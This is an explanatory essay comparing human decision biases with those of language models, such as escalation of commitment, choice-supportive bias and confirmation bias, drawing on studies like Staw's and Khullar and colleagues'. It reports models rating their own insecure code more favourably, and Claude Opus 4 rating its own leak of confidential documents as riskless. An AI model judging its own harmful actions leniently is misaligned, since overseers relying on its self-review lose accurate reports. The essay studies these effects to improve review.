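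Putting money into a struggling division isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may be the one that most needs research. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to work out which investment would earn more, so they could have justified either. The effect of responsibility is stronger evidence of bias. The company's prospects don't depend on who made the first decision, so students given the same figures should make the same investment whether or not they made that decision themselves.

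Even this comparison has a weakness, because the students who made the first decision were free to pick the division they liked better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all students prefer each division. After bad results, every student still gives $12 million to a division they prefer and $8 million to one they don't, whoever funded it first. Students who made the first choice all funded their favourite, so they reinvest $12 million on average. Students who inherited the choice agree with it only half the time, so they reinvest

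0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = $10 million

The $2 million gap looks like escalation, even though choosing made no one more committed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raised this objection in 2009 and reported evidence for it. The objection closely resembles Chen and Risen's criticism of the rating experiments.

Attempts to repeat Staw's results have had mixed success. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with advertising and product-design decisions, using 365 people who had all made the first choice themselves. On average, they reinvested 54 per cent after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) tested responsibility directly in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, also with 365 people. Responsibility made almost no difference, and participants put more into whichever division was doing better.

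However, Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's high-responsibility students had briefly justified their first choice in writing. They had a good reason, since writing a justification could affect decisions by helping people remember the information. But Cialdini would expect an active, written commitment to strengthen escalation, so leaving it out may have weakened the effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 students, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without either. Together, these studies make it plausible that people escalate after a bad personal decision in some settings, but they don't justify expecting this of every human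 or every humanlike model.

### How sunk costs differ

Staw's finding is different from the sunk-cost effect, though people often describe it as the sunk-cost fallacy. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines the sunk-cost effect as the tendency for unrecoverable past investments to influence people's decisions. This can happen without a failing project or a bad decision to defend.

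Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer showed this in 1985 by giving randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. During the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 attended about 4.1 plays on average, compared with about 3.3 for those with a discount. All of them had decided to buy a ticket, so the groups differed only in what they had paid. In Staw's experiment, by contrast, the company had already spent $10 million in every group, so the amount spent cannot explain why some groups reinvested more than others.

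Some attempts to replicate the sunk-cost effect have also failed, but Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, found behaviour consistent with it when real rewards were at stake. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a clearly better one, but 23 per cent kept the original. About a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to value something more because they own it, and the rest came from the work they had put in or from other causes.

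### A model as investor

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran a version of Staw's task 2,000 times on OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with the runs divided equally among the four groups. The table shows how much of the final $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
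|---|---|---|
| Staw's students themselves | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| o4-mini itself | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| o4-mini's predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from a failing division regardless of who had chosen it, and slightly more when it had made the choice itself, which is the opposite of escalation. But the half-million-dollar difference may not come from responsibility. Staw had students write their names on each page to make them feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues instead told the model that senior managers were watching closely and that the executive's job depended on sound judgement. The low-responsibility prompt had no such warning, so the extra caution could come from scrutiny. That prompt also said the company had hired the new executive because it was unhappy with its earlier research leadership, which would be another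 reason to drop the predecessor's choice.

Prior preference could produce a false escalation effect in students, but it can't explain this result, because it should have led the model to give more money to the division it had picked. But o4-mini may have recognised the task. The prompts kept Staw's two divisions and the dates 1967 and 1972, and business courses often use such cases to warn students against putting more money into failing investments. The model could have learned both the human result and the usual advice against it. Recognition might therefore have hidden a humanlike effect here, although it might have produced one in the GPT-4o essay experiment. Changing the names, dates and industry would be an easy way to test whether recognition affected the result.

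In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. In 500 attempts, it never supported a proposal to put more money into a division that had done badly. The other figures are hard to interpret. After good results, the model supported reinvesting in the successful division only 5.6 per cent of the time and moving the money elsewhere 85.8 per cent of the time. As an investor, the same model had given the successful division about 70 per cent of the budget. It would be odd for its advice to differ so much from its own choices, so the scoring or the wording of the proposals may be responsible.

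### Two models making one decision

The results changed when Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before investing. The first investment had gone badly in every run. Pairs of equals, who had to decide together, escalated in 99.2 per cent of 251 runs. When one copy was a vice-president who made the decision and the other was an adviser, the rate was 46.2 per cent across 249 runs.

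The difference between the two kinds of pair is large, but it doesn't show that discussion causes escalation. The study had no condition in which a single model worked through the same material for as long, and the solo investors in the first study had different prompts. The study also had no pairs that inherited somebody else's decision, so the 99.2 per cent can't be attributed to commitment. Two equals might converge on the original division even if neither had any connection with it, because language models often agree with what they have just read, and each message of agreement becomes part of the context for the next.

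The reported allocations are also inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues give the average share going to consumer products as 0.462 for unequal pairs and 0.992 for equal pairs, but 0.487 for all pairs combined. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The first two figures are identical to the escalation rates and were probably copied from there. If so, the paper doesn't show how much money either kind of pair put into the failing division. The 99.2 per cent escalation rate for equal pairs could mean that they gave it far more than half the money, or only somewhat more.

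A better experiment would give both kinds of pair the same failing division, described as their own earlier choice in half the runs and as a predecessor's in the other half. It would also include a single model that writes as much text as a pair. Escalation of commitment predicts that pairs will be more willing to fund the division when the earlier choice was their own. If pairs of equals agree just as readily to fund a predecessor's choice, the problem is agreement between models, which would need a different remedy.

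### An executive with a personal stake

Barkett and colleagues got their most humanlike result in their last study. They told o4-mini to act as a long-serving vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades. The division was declining while its competitor was gaining momentum. His stock options depended on the declining division, and his reputation and job were at risk. He was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. Across 2,000 runs, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget.

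The experiment had no comparison condition that left out the personal details, so we can't tell how large the story's effect is or which detail matters. Barkett and colleagues tested the average against 50 per cent, which assumes that an unbiased executive would split the money equally. But this division was doing worse than the other, and the solo investors in their first study gave a failing division less than a quarter of the budget. An unbiased answer might therefore be well below 50 per cent, which would make the story's effect even larger than it seems.

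The stock options make the decision especially hard to interpret. An executive whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, even if he joined the company yesterday. This conflict of interest could explain the decision without any attachment to the past. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the twenty years of support but tie the options to the growing division, so that the executive's history and his financial interest favor different divisions. Another version could give a newly hired executive the same options and family expenses but no history with either division.

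The 2,000 runs also contain less variety than one might expect from so many. The first quartile and the median of the allocations are both 64.61 per cent, and the third quartile and the maximum are both 83.60 per cent. So at least a quarter of the runs must have allocated exactly 64.61 per cent, and about another quarter exactly 83.60 per cent.

Even with a proper control, the study would test role-playing more than commitment. The model had made no earlier decision. The prompt only described the twenty years, and the model chose what a man with that past would probably do. In the first study, o4-mini had made the earlier choice itself, and it cut the funding. These two results suggest that a description of a committed person can influence the model more than its own earlier decision does, but the prompts differed in so many ways that this is only a hypothesis to test.

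Role-playing could still cause harm. If a company tells an agent that it is a loyal defender of a product, the agent may waste money on the product whether or not anything in the network resembles loyalty. Rewriting the description might be a simple remedy if the behaviour comes from the role, but it would help much less if the behaviour came from the agent's own investments during a task.

### Investments that an agent really makes

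Agents on long tasks make investments, because each command uses some of their limited steps. The coding agents described in the first section, which stuck to a wrong diagnosis or kept faulty code, may have been escalating their commitment, but persistence alone doesn't show that the steps already spent influenced them.

Suppose an agent has used 60 of its 100 steps, and has a 30 per cent chance of success if it continues and a 20 per cent chance if it starts again with the remaining 40. By Shen and colleagues' rule for restarting, it should continue. If a failed test then lowers its chance of success on the current path to 10 per cent, it should start again. The 60 steps matter only through what they produced, such as useful code or knowledge of the files, which the chances of success already include. An agent shows a sunk-cost effect if it continues more often because the same code took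 longer to write.

Researchers could measure this by giving agents identical files, identical evidence of a fault and the same number of remaining steps, and changing only the number of steps that the notes list for the work so far, 5 in some runs and 500 in others. A small complication is that an agent might reasonably infer from 500 steps that the problem is hard, and so that a fresh start is less likely to succeed. Telling the agent how often fresh starts had succeeded on this task would reduce this difference in expectations.

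Testing for escalation in Staw's sense requires a different comparison, between agents that inherited a failing investment and agents that made it themselves. Li and colleagues studied only the first kind. Their agents inherited faulty code from another agent, like the students in Staw's experiment who inherited an investment from another executive. A second group could start from the same code but have written it themselves. These agents would also have a long record of their work, so the experimenter could keep the full record in some runs and replace it with a short summary in others, to separate the effect of authorship from that of the extra text. If agents abandoned their own faulty code about as often as inherited code, their persistence would have little to do with having made the investment.

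## Standing by one's own earlier answer

An agent that has written faulty code can do harm just by judging the code to be fine, even if it does no more work on it. Humans also tend to judge an option more favourably because they chose it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

Much of the human evidence comes from tests of memory. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to choose between two imaginary roommates, job candidates or blind dates, each with a list of good and bad features. Between 5 and 45 minutes later, the students saw the features again, mixed with some new ones, and said which option each had belonged to. They attributed more of the good features to the option they had chosen, and sometimes more of the bad ones to the option they had rejected. The average bias toward the chosen option was between 0.22 and 0.44 standard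 deviations. In three of the five versions, it also appeared for new features, which had belonged to neither option, so selective attention while choosing can't be the whole explanation.

Mather and colleagues explained this bias as an inference people make because they assume they picked the better option. If they can't remember whether the roommate from England or the one from California was "rarely in a bad mood", they guess it was the one they chose. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect doesn't seem to need strong emotion or a strong wish to have been right, although either could make it larger.

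Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, separated the effect of choosing an option from the effect of believing one had chosen it. A week after students made their choices, the experimenters "reminded" them which options they had picked, and half of the reminders in the analysis were false. Among the 48 students who seemed to accept the false reminders, the bias toward the supposedly chosen option was 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 after true reminders. Chen and Risen's objection that a choice reveals an existing preference can't explain the bias after false reminders, because these students had originally picked the other option. Earlier experiments had also found no bias when people received an option at random, which gave them no reason to think it was better.

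The human effect therefore depends on what people believe they chose. That belief is easier to compare with something in a language model than discomfort or effort is, because a model also has only a record of its earlier choice.

Choice-supportive bias differs from a preference for one's own style of writing. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work linking GPT-4's preference for its own writing to its ability to recognise that writing, and other work in which models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, as their own text usually is. This preference appears when a model compares different texts, and it may be justified if the grading model is also the better writer. To test for choice-supportive bias, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change only whether it is presented as the model's own.

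### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with questions about geography. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Each trial had four steps:

1. The model answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3.
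2. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b", which they rescaled to match how often it was right.
3. They showed the model the question again, with its own answer either visible or replaced by "xx".
4. They told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had agreed, had disagreed or had given an answer that was also replaced by "xx". The model then gave its final answer.

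The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could give it any opinion and any accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of conditions.

The model's final answer differed from its first in 32.5 per cent of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Most of the difference came from trials with opposing advice, where the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. When the adviser's answer was missing, the model never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12 per cent of the time, through random variation and small differences in the prompt.

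Seeing its earlier answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it gave the model no new information about the city. This is a better sign of bias than changing its answer less often, because a model that rates two options as equally likely does as well by repeating its first answer as by switching.

Larger models showed the same bias. The difference in how often they changed their answers was 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, although Kumaran and colleagues tested o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition.

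### How much an earlier answer should count

Bayes' rule gives the ideal response to advice. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in option A, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time names option B. If A is correct, the adviser had a 30 per cent chance of saying B, and if B is correct, a 70 per cent chance. The model's confidence in A should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

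The model should keep its answer but be less confident in it than before. If the adviser had named A, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.90. An adviser who is right half the time should not change the model's confidence.

This calculation assumes that the adviser and the model make mistakes independently. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that its adviser had learned from the same data, so it may have been reasonable to assume that the two shared some errors. Agreement would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

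A model that is 80 per cent confident in an answer should stay at 80 per cent when it sees that answer again. The answer came from the same knowledge as its confidence, so it adds no evidence. If the model instead counted that knowledge twice, by treating its answer as an independent opinion that was right 80 per cent of the time, its odds would rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and its confidence to 94 per cent.

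The same reasoning applies to the coding agent that starts a session with a note that the fault is in GridSpec. Suppose GridSpec and SubFigure are the only candidates and were equally likely at first, and the agent's searches find the right place 80 per cent of the time. If the search results are gone, the agent should trust the note as much as it would an adviser with that record, and be 80 per cent confident in GridSpec. If the results are still in the context, the agent should use them and give the note no extra weight.

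Suppose the agent then opens a file whose contents are four times as likely if the fault is in SubFigure as if it is in GridSpec. Its odds should return to even, whether it started from the note or from the results. An agent that still strongly favours GridSpec is giving its earlier conclusion too much weight.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Gemma was also too sensitive to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the example above, the ideal fall is 17 points. A fall 2.6 times as large would take confidence from 80 per cent to below 40, so the model would abandon its first answer even though the evidence still favoured it. Supporting advice had close to the right effect, at 1.1 times the ideal.

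This ratio can be misleading because it becomes very large when the ideal change is close to zero. But the model's answers show the same problem. Kumaran and colleagues found the initial confidence at which Gemma switched answers half the time when its first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it. An ideal observer would switch half the time when its confidence equalled the adviser's accuracy.

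| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal point of even split | Gemma's point of even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the top row is no more accurate than a coin toss, but the model still followed its advice more than half the time when it was less than 77 per cent sure of its own answer.

This oversensitivity can coexist with stubbornness because the two depend on different parts of the context. Showing the model its own answer raises its confidence in that answer, and showing it an opposing answer lowers that confidence. The next table shows how many percentage points average confidence in the first answer was above or below the ideal.

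| Model | Answer hidden, no advice | Answer visible, no advice | Answer hidden, opposing advice | Answer visible, opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −15 | +14 | −31 | −25 |

When its earlier answer was visible and an adviser opposed it, Gemma 3 27B looked almost perfectly calibrated, but only because two large errors cancelled out. GPT-4o was overconfident and tended to keep its answer when asked to double-check it, but it gave way far too easily when someone disagreed. After opposing advice, it dropped a visible answer 83.8 per cent of the time, nearly as often as a hidden one.

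Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But they point out that general deference should also make models give too much weight to supporting advice, which they hardly did. Alternatively, models may have learned that people rarely bring up a different answer unless they think the first was wrong. They could then treat any mention of a different answer as a sign of error, however accurate the prompt says the advice is. Comparing models before and after preference training would help separate these explanations.

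This second bias doesn't look especially human. People tend to make too little use of advice, according to research described in University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026). Anyone who argues that models simply absorbed human stubbornness would have to explain why models stand by their own answers but give too much weight to objections.

### A model as judge of its own work

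Khullar and colleagues call a similar effect self-attribution bias. As the first section described, models often rated the same code or action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in a fresh conversation.

Some of the shifts were large enough to matter in practice. In one test, the researchers planted comments in code files that tempted models to write insecure code, then asked whether to approve the result. A model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when it was presented as the model's own. In another test, Claude Opus 4 had leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when asked as a follow-up to its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

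A model could be more generous to its own work and still be a useful judge, as long as it was equally generous to good and bad work. To check this, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of code that passes its tests is rated higher than one that fails, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding two points to every rating would leave AUROC unchanged because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

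The fall reported in the first section, from 0.99 in a fresh context to between 0.89 and 0.92 for the model's own work, therefore means that the model judged less accurately, not just more leniently. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code that GPT-5 had written, the score stayed at 0.99 even when the code appeared in Claude's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested placement with much shorter texts. They gave six open models multiple-choice exam questions, placed each of the four possible answers in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For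 GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points in the same direction.

Only one of the four answers to each question was right, so a model's confidence in the four answers should have added up to 100 per cent. The average totals were between 135 and 243 per cent when the answers were in the user's turn, and between 198 and 315 per cent when they were in the model's own turn. The request for a percentage also referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which could account for part of the gap.

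Moving the answer to the user's turn improved the models' calibration, bringing their confidence closer to how often they were right. But the models were overconfident in both conditions, so anything that lowered their confidence would have helped. The AUROC results are stronger evidence that a model judges its work better when the work isn't presented as its own.

### When saying "you" matters

Explicitly telling a model that it wrote or chose something has had different effects across experiments. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the statement hardly changed ratings of code. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. They had one agent choose between two candidates and another interpret neutral facts about each. On a scale from −5 to 5, the interpretations averaged 2.30 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for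 the rejected one. When they changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the second agent's prompt, the averages moved further apart, to 3.50 and −2.3.

The margins of error for these averages are so wide that the change could be due to chance, though these margins may be mislabeled standard deviations. If the effect is real, the two results are fairly consistent. A label adds little when the model judges code, because code contains a great deal of evidence about its own quality. A neutral fact about a candidate contains almost no such evidence, so the model relies mostly on the label. Mather and colleagues similarly expected people to rely on what they chose mainly when they remember little else.

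The interpretations also show why a favourable judgement needn't be a bias. If someone has picked a candidate after reading about both, it is reasonable to suspect that candidate is the better one. The 284 people who did a version of the task in which they made the choice themselves gave their chosen candidate an average of 2.11 and the other −2.17, a gap about as large as the agent's.

Zhuang and colleagues also gave 17 models the memory test from Henkel and Mather. Most models were more likely to credit a good feature to the option they had chosen, even though the full lists were still in their context. The bias was generally smaller in larger models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. OpenAI's models also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option, which isn't choice-supportive because it makes the choice look worse. A simpler explanation is that the chosen option's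 name had become more prominent in the context, which is a form of carry-over.

### What might cause the bias

Several processes could make a model favour its own answer, and the experiments rule out some of them in some settings.

Blind copying is the easiest explanation to dismiss. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when its correct answer was visible, so it must have been reading the question again. But the question was so easy that Gemma's knowledge could override even a strong tendency to copy the visible answer. A weaker form of copying could still matter when the model is unsure.

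Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the bias arises because text in the context outweighs what a model knows from training. They invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The bias hardly changed, with the model switching 33.2 per cent of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 17.2 per cent when it was visible. This also weakens the comparison with human memory, because people are thought to rely on their choice to fill gaps in what they remember, whereas the model could have looked up every fact.

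*Repeating the same mistake* is a more natural explanation for the code results. A model that misunderstood a bug when writing a repair may misunderstand it again when reviewing the repair. This can't explain the geography results, because the same network faced the same question whether its answer was visible or hidden. It also can't fully explain the code results, because the models spotted nearly all the failures when they saw the same code in a fresh context, but did so less reliably in the context where they had written it.

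Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about the risks of its code did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested only one model on one task, so other models may respond differently. They suspect that where the bias did weaken, the long reasoning had made the code look less like something the model had just written.

*Recognising familiar text* fits the finding that models were most lenient toward code they had actually produced. Seven of the ten models judged essays they had not written more harshly, on average, when the essays appeared in their own turn. But a single-letter answer has no style to recognise, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the effect even for answers the model would not have picked. Familiarity may therefore add to the bias in long texts, but it can't be the only cause.

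A model might also infer that an answer's author is competent. Training makes the Assistant knowledgeable, so the model may assume that an answer in the Assistant's turn is probably correct, much as people assume that they picked the better roommate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly propose that the model assumes it would only have given an answer it was confident in. This explains the results with single letters well, but it doesn't explain as well why code by another model gains so little from being placed in the Assistant's turn, unless the model can tell that the Assistant didn't write it.

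The last candidate is something like *self-justification*, in which the model favours an answer because it is committed to having been right. Kumaran and colleagues write of "a drive for self-consistency", and their main evidence is an experiment in which they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma switching 31.3 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was visible.

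Gemma gave weight to its own earlier answer and ignored agreement from a second model. An ideal observer would do the reverse, because the model's own answer adds no evidence, while agreement from a second model does if that model is better than chance.

However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and it gave no such warning about Gemma's own answers. Gemma may have discounted the answer because its source sounded unreliable, rather than because it came from another model. A fairer comparison would state the same accuracy for both. A further test could leave the answer in Gemma's turn but say that a coin toss had produced it. People show no bias toward options they receive at random. Gemma's bias should also disappear if it comes from inferring competence, but remain if Gemma simply favors the letter it can see.

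The best-supported of these explanations is that the model infers that the earlier answer came from a competent author, with familiarity adding to the effect in longer texts. If so, the comparison with people is stronger here than it was for cognitive dissonance, because the model behaves similarly and Mather and colleagues attribute the human effect to a similar inference. People may also remember their choices more favorably to avoid regret, but nothing in these experiments suggests that models do.

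### Removing the earlier answer

If seeing its earlier answer biases a model, hiding that answer should help. When no adviser disagreed, hiding it reduced Gemma 3 12B's average error from 21 points to almost nothing. GPT-4o, however, went from 14 points overconfident to 15 points underconfident. This may be partly due to the prompt's statement that the original answer "has been replaced by xx", which could suggest that something was wrong with that answer.

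Hiding a model's earlier answer from it can also do harm when somebody objects. Both Gemma models were close to the ideal when they could see their own answer and the opposing one, but far too easily persuaded when they could see only the opposing one. A developer who wants a model to settle a disagreement may do better to show it both answers in random order, without saying who gave them, though none of these studies tested that.

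For code and other actions, Khullar and colleagues recommend putting the work into a new context and asking for a judgement there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the software can't reuse its earlier computation on the conversation. The reviewer also lacks what the agent learned while doing the work. A sensible compromise would be to pass on the original request, the code and the test results, but leave out the agent's opinion of its own work. For simple questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, which is to present the model's answer as though the user had supplied it.

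No person could use either remedy on themselves. A person asked how confident they are remembers both the answer and the confidence, whereas Kumaran and colleagues could measure Gemma's confidence and then continue as if they had never asked. Waiting doesn't solve the problem. When Henkel and Mather tested 80 students two days after they had made five choices, 50 of them misremembered at least one, and they then favoured the option they wrongly believed they had chosen. Experimenters can sometimes swap a person's choice without the person noticing, as a later section describes, but that replaces one remembered choice with another. People can ask a colleague to review their work, but a colleague has different knowledge and skills, whereas a model in a fresh context is the same network with the same abilities.

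Developers who keep the cheaper follow-up question need to test it on work the model has just produced. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the reviewer would have scored 0.99 in a test on another model's code, and the problem would not have shown up.

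## Confirmation bias in testing ideas

When a coding agent suspects GridSpec, confirmation bias can affect which file it opens next and how it interprets the contents. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term for selectivity that people are unaware of, so it doesn't cover a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose.

Confirmation bias covers three tendencies. People may choose tests they expect to support their idea. They may interpret results in its favour, for example by looking harder for flaws in a study that contradicts it. They may also recall the evidence as more supportive than it was. Nickerson describes work by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults did this, sometimes by misremembering the evidence and sometimes their own theory.

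The closest equivalent to recall in a language-model agent is writing a summary, because results that the summary omits can no longer count against the idea. An experimenter could have an agent summarise a session with equally many results for and against its current idea, then count how many of each the summary includes. The experiments on models described below concern the choice of tests and the interpretation of results.

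### Wason's number task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The students proposed other sets of three numbers and gave a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

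Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 began with a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The most common mistake was "increasing by two". One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, then announced that each number was two more than the last. All four sets fit both her rule and the real one, so none of them could have shown her that she was wrong.

Wason divided the number of tests that conflicted with a student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. The average ratio was 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first rule was wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had tried nothing that conflicted with their reasons. The 22 had also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 tests compared with 8 for the six, so impatience may explain some of the difference. But students did not always abandon a rule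 after learning it was wrong. In more than half of such cases, the student's next test still fit the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

Information theory shows what was wrong with the 19-year-old's tests. Suppose a student thinks that "rises by two" and "any rising numbers" are equally likely, and considers nothing else. The student's uncertainty, measured in bits, is

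H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1

and a test is worth the amount by which it reduces H on average. Both rules predict a yes for 8-10-12, so the answer leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit and the test gives no information. For 1-2-3, "rises by two" predicts a no and "any rising numbers" predicts a yes. Either answer settles the matter, so the test gives one bit. A student who was already 90 per cent sure of "rises by two" would gain less from 1-2-3, about 0.47 bits on average, but would still gain nothing from 8-10-12.

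### When it makes sense to expect a yes

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that Wason's participants had shown a preference for *positive tests*, which check cases that fit the person's current idea. This differs from avoiding evidence against the idea, because a positive test can show that the idea is wrong.

Suppose the hidden rule is "consecutive even numbers" and a student believes it is "rises by two". The set 1-3-5 is a positive test because it fits the student's idea, and the experimenter's "no" refutes that idea. Negative tests cannot refute it, because any set that doesn't rise by two also isn't a run of consecutive even numbers, so the experimenter will always say no, as the student expects.

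| Test | If the rule is "rises by two" | If it is "any rising numbers" | If it is "consecutive even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes | No |
| 1-3-5 | Yes | Yes | No |

For someone who believes the rule is "rises by two", 1-2-3 is a negative test and 1-3-5 is a positive test. If all three rules are equally likely, the two tests are equally good, since each gives 0.92 bits of information. Wason deliberately chose a rule so broad that only negative tests could expose the usual mistakes.

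Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are more likely to find an error when the thing to be explained is rare. In an invented example, 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 10 people, 4 of them correctly. A positive test, which examines someone the rule picks out, finds a mistake 6 times in 10, compared with 6 times in 990 for a negative test, which examines someone it passes over. In general, if a rule picks out as many cases as there really are, and these make up a proportion p of the total, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to find an error as a negative test, or 99 times here.

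Software faults are rare in this sense. If a fault is in one of 500 files and an agent is 40 per cent sure that it is in GridSpec, opening GridSpec gives about 0.97 bits of information, assuming the agent would recognise the fault on sight. Opening one of the other files at random gives about 0.01 bits. An agent that looks first where it expects to find the fault is therefore searching well. It makes a mistake if it finds nothing there and keeps looking in the same place.

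### Language models on the number task

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned Wason's task into 80 games for language models. Each game started with three numbers that fit four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, 97, 67 and 37 fit "all prime", "at least one prime", "all positive" and "in non-increasing order". In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fit the hidden rule. It received no feedback on its guesses, and a game counted as a success if any guess was right.

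The researchers used a second model to turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next test fit the guess. They then divided the number of disconfirming tests by the number of confirming ones, as Wason had. They pooled all the games, while Wason averaged over people and also compared each test with earlier reasons, so the human and model figures are only roughly comparable.

The study's count of eleven models includes three models twice, once with and once without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it replies.

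| Model | Found the rule | Disconfirming tests per confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B, thinking | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 50% | 0.36 |
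| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model ran more confirming tests than disconfirming ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from testing, because all its successes were first guesses made before it had tried any numbers. Among both thinking and non-thinking models, those with higher ratios tended to find more rules.

Yet when Jhaveri and colleagues turned on thinking mode, all three Qwen3 models found more rules even though their ratios fell by more than half. The longer reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same answers. The best current models are well ahead of those in the table and would probably find more of the rules, but we can't predict from these results how they would choose their tests.

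### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have long tried to counter confirmation bias by having people consider the opposite of what they believe. Nickerson reports that people who volunteered reasons only for their own side of an issue could also produce reasons for the other side when asked. If people have this ability but don't use it, instructing them to use it may be enough to counter the bias.

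Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two instructions from human studies of Wason's task. *Think-in-Opposites* told the model to pick one feature of the example, such as being in rising order, and test numbers with the opposite feature. *Dual-Goal* told it to find two rules, one for sets called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which don't. The environment then answered "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. Averaging the results for each kind of model gives:

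| Instruction | Thinking models: found the rule | Thinking models: ratio | Other models: found the rule | Other models: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
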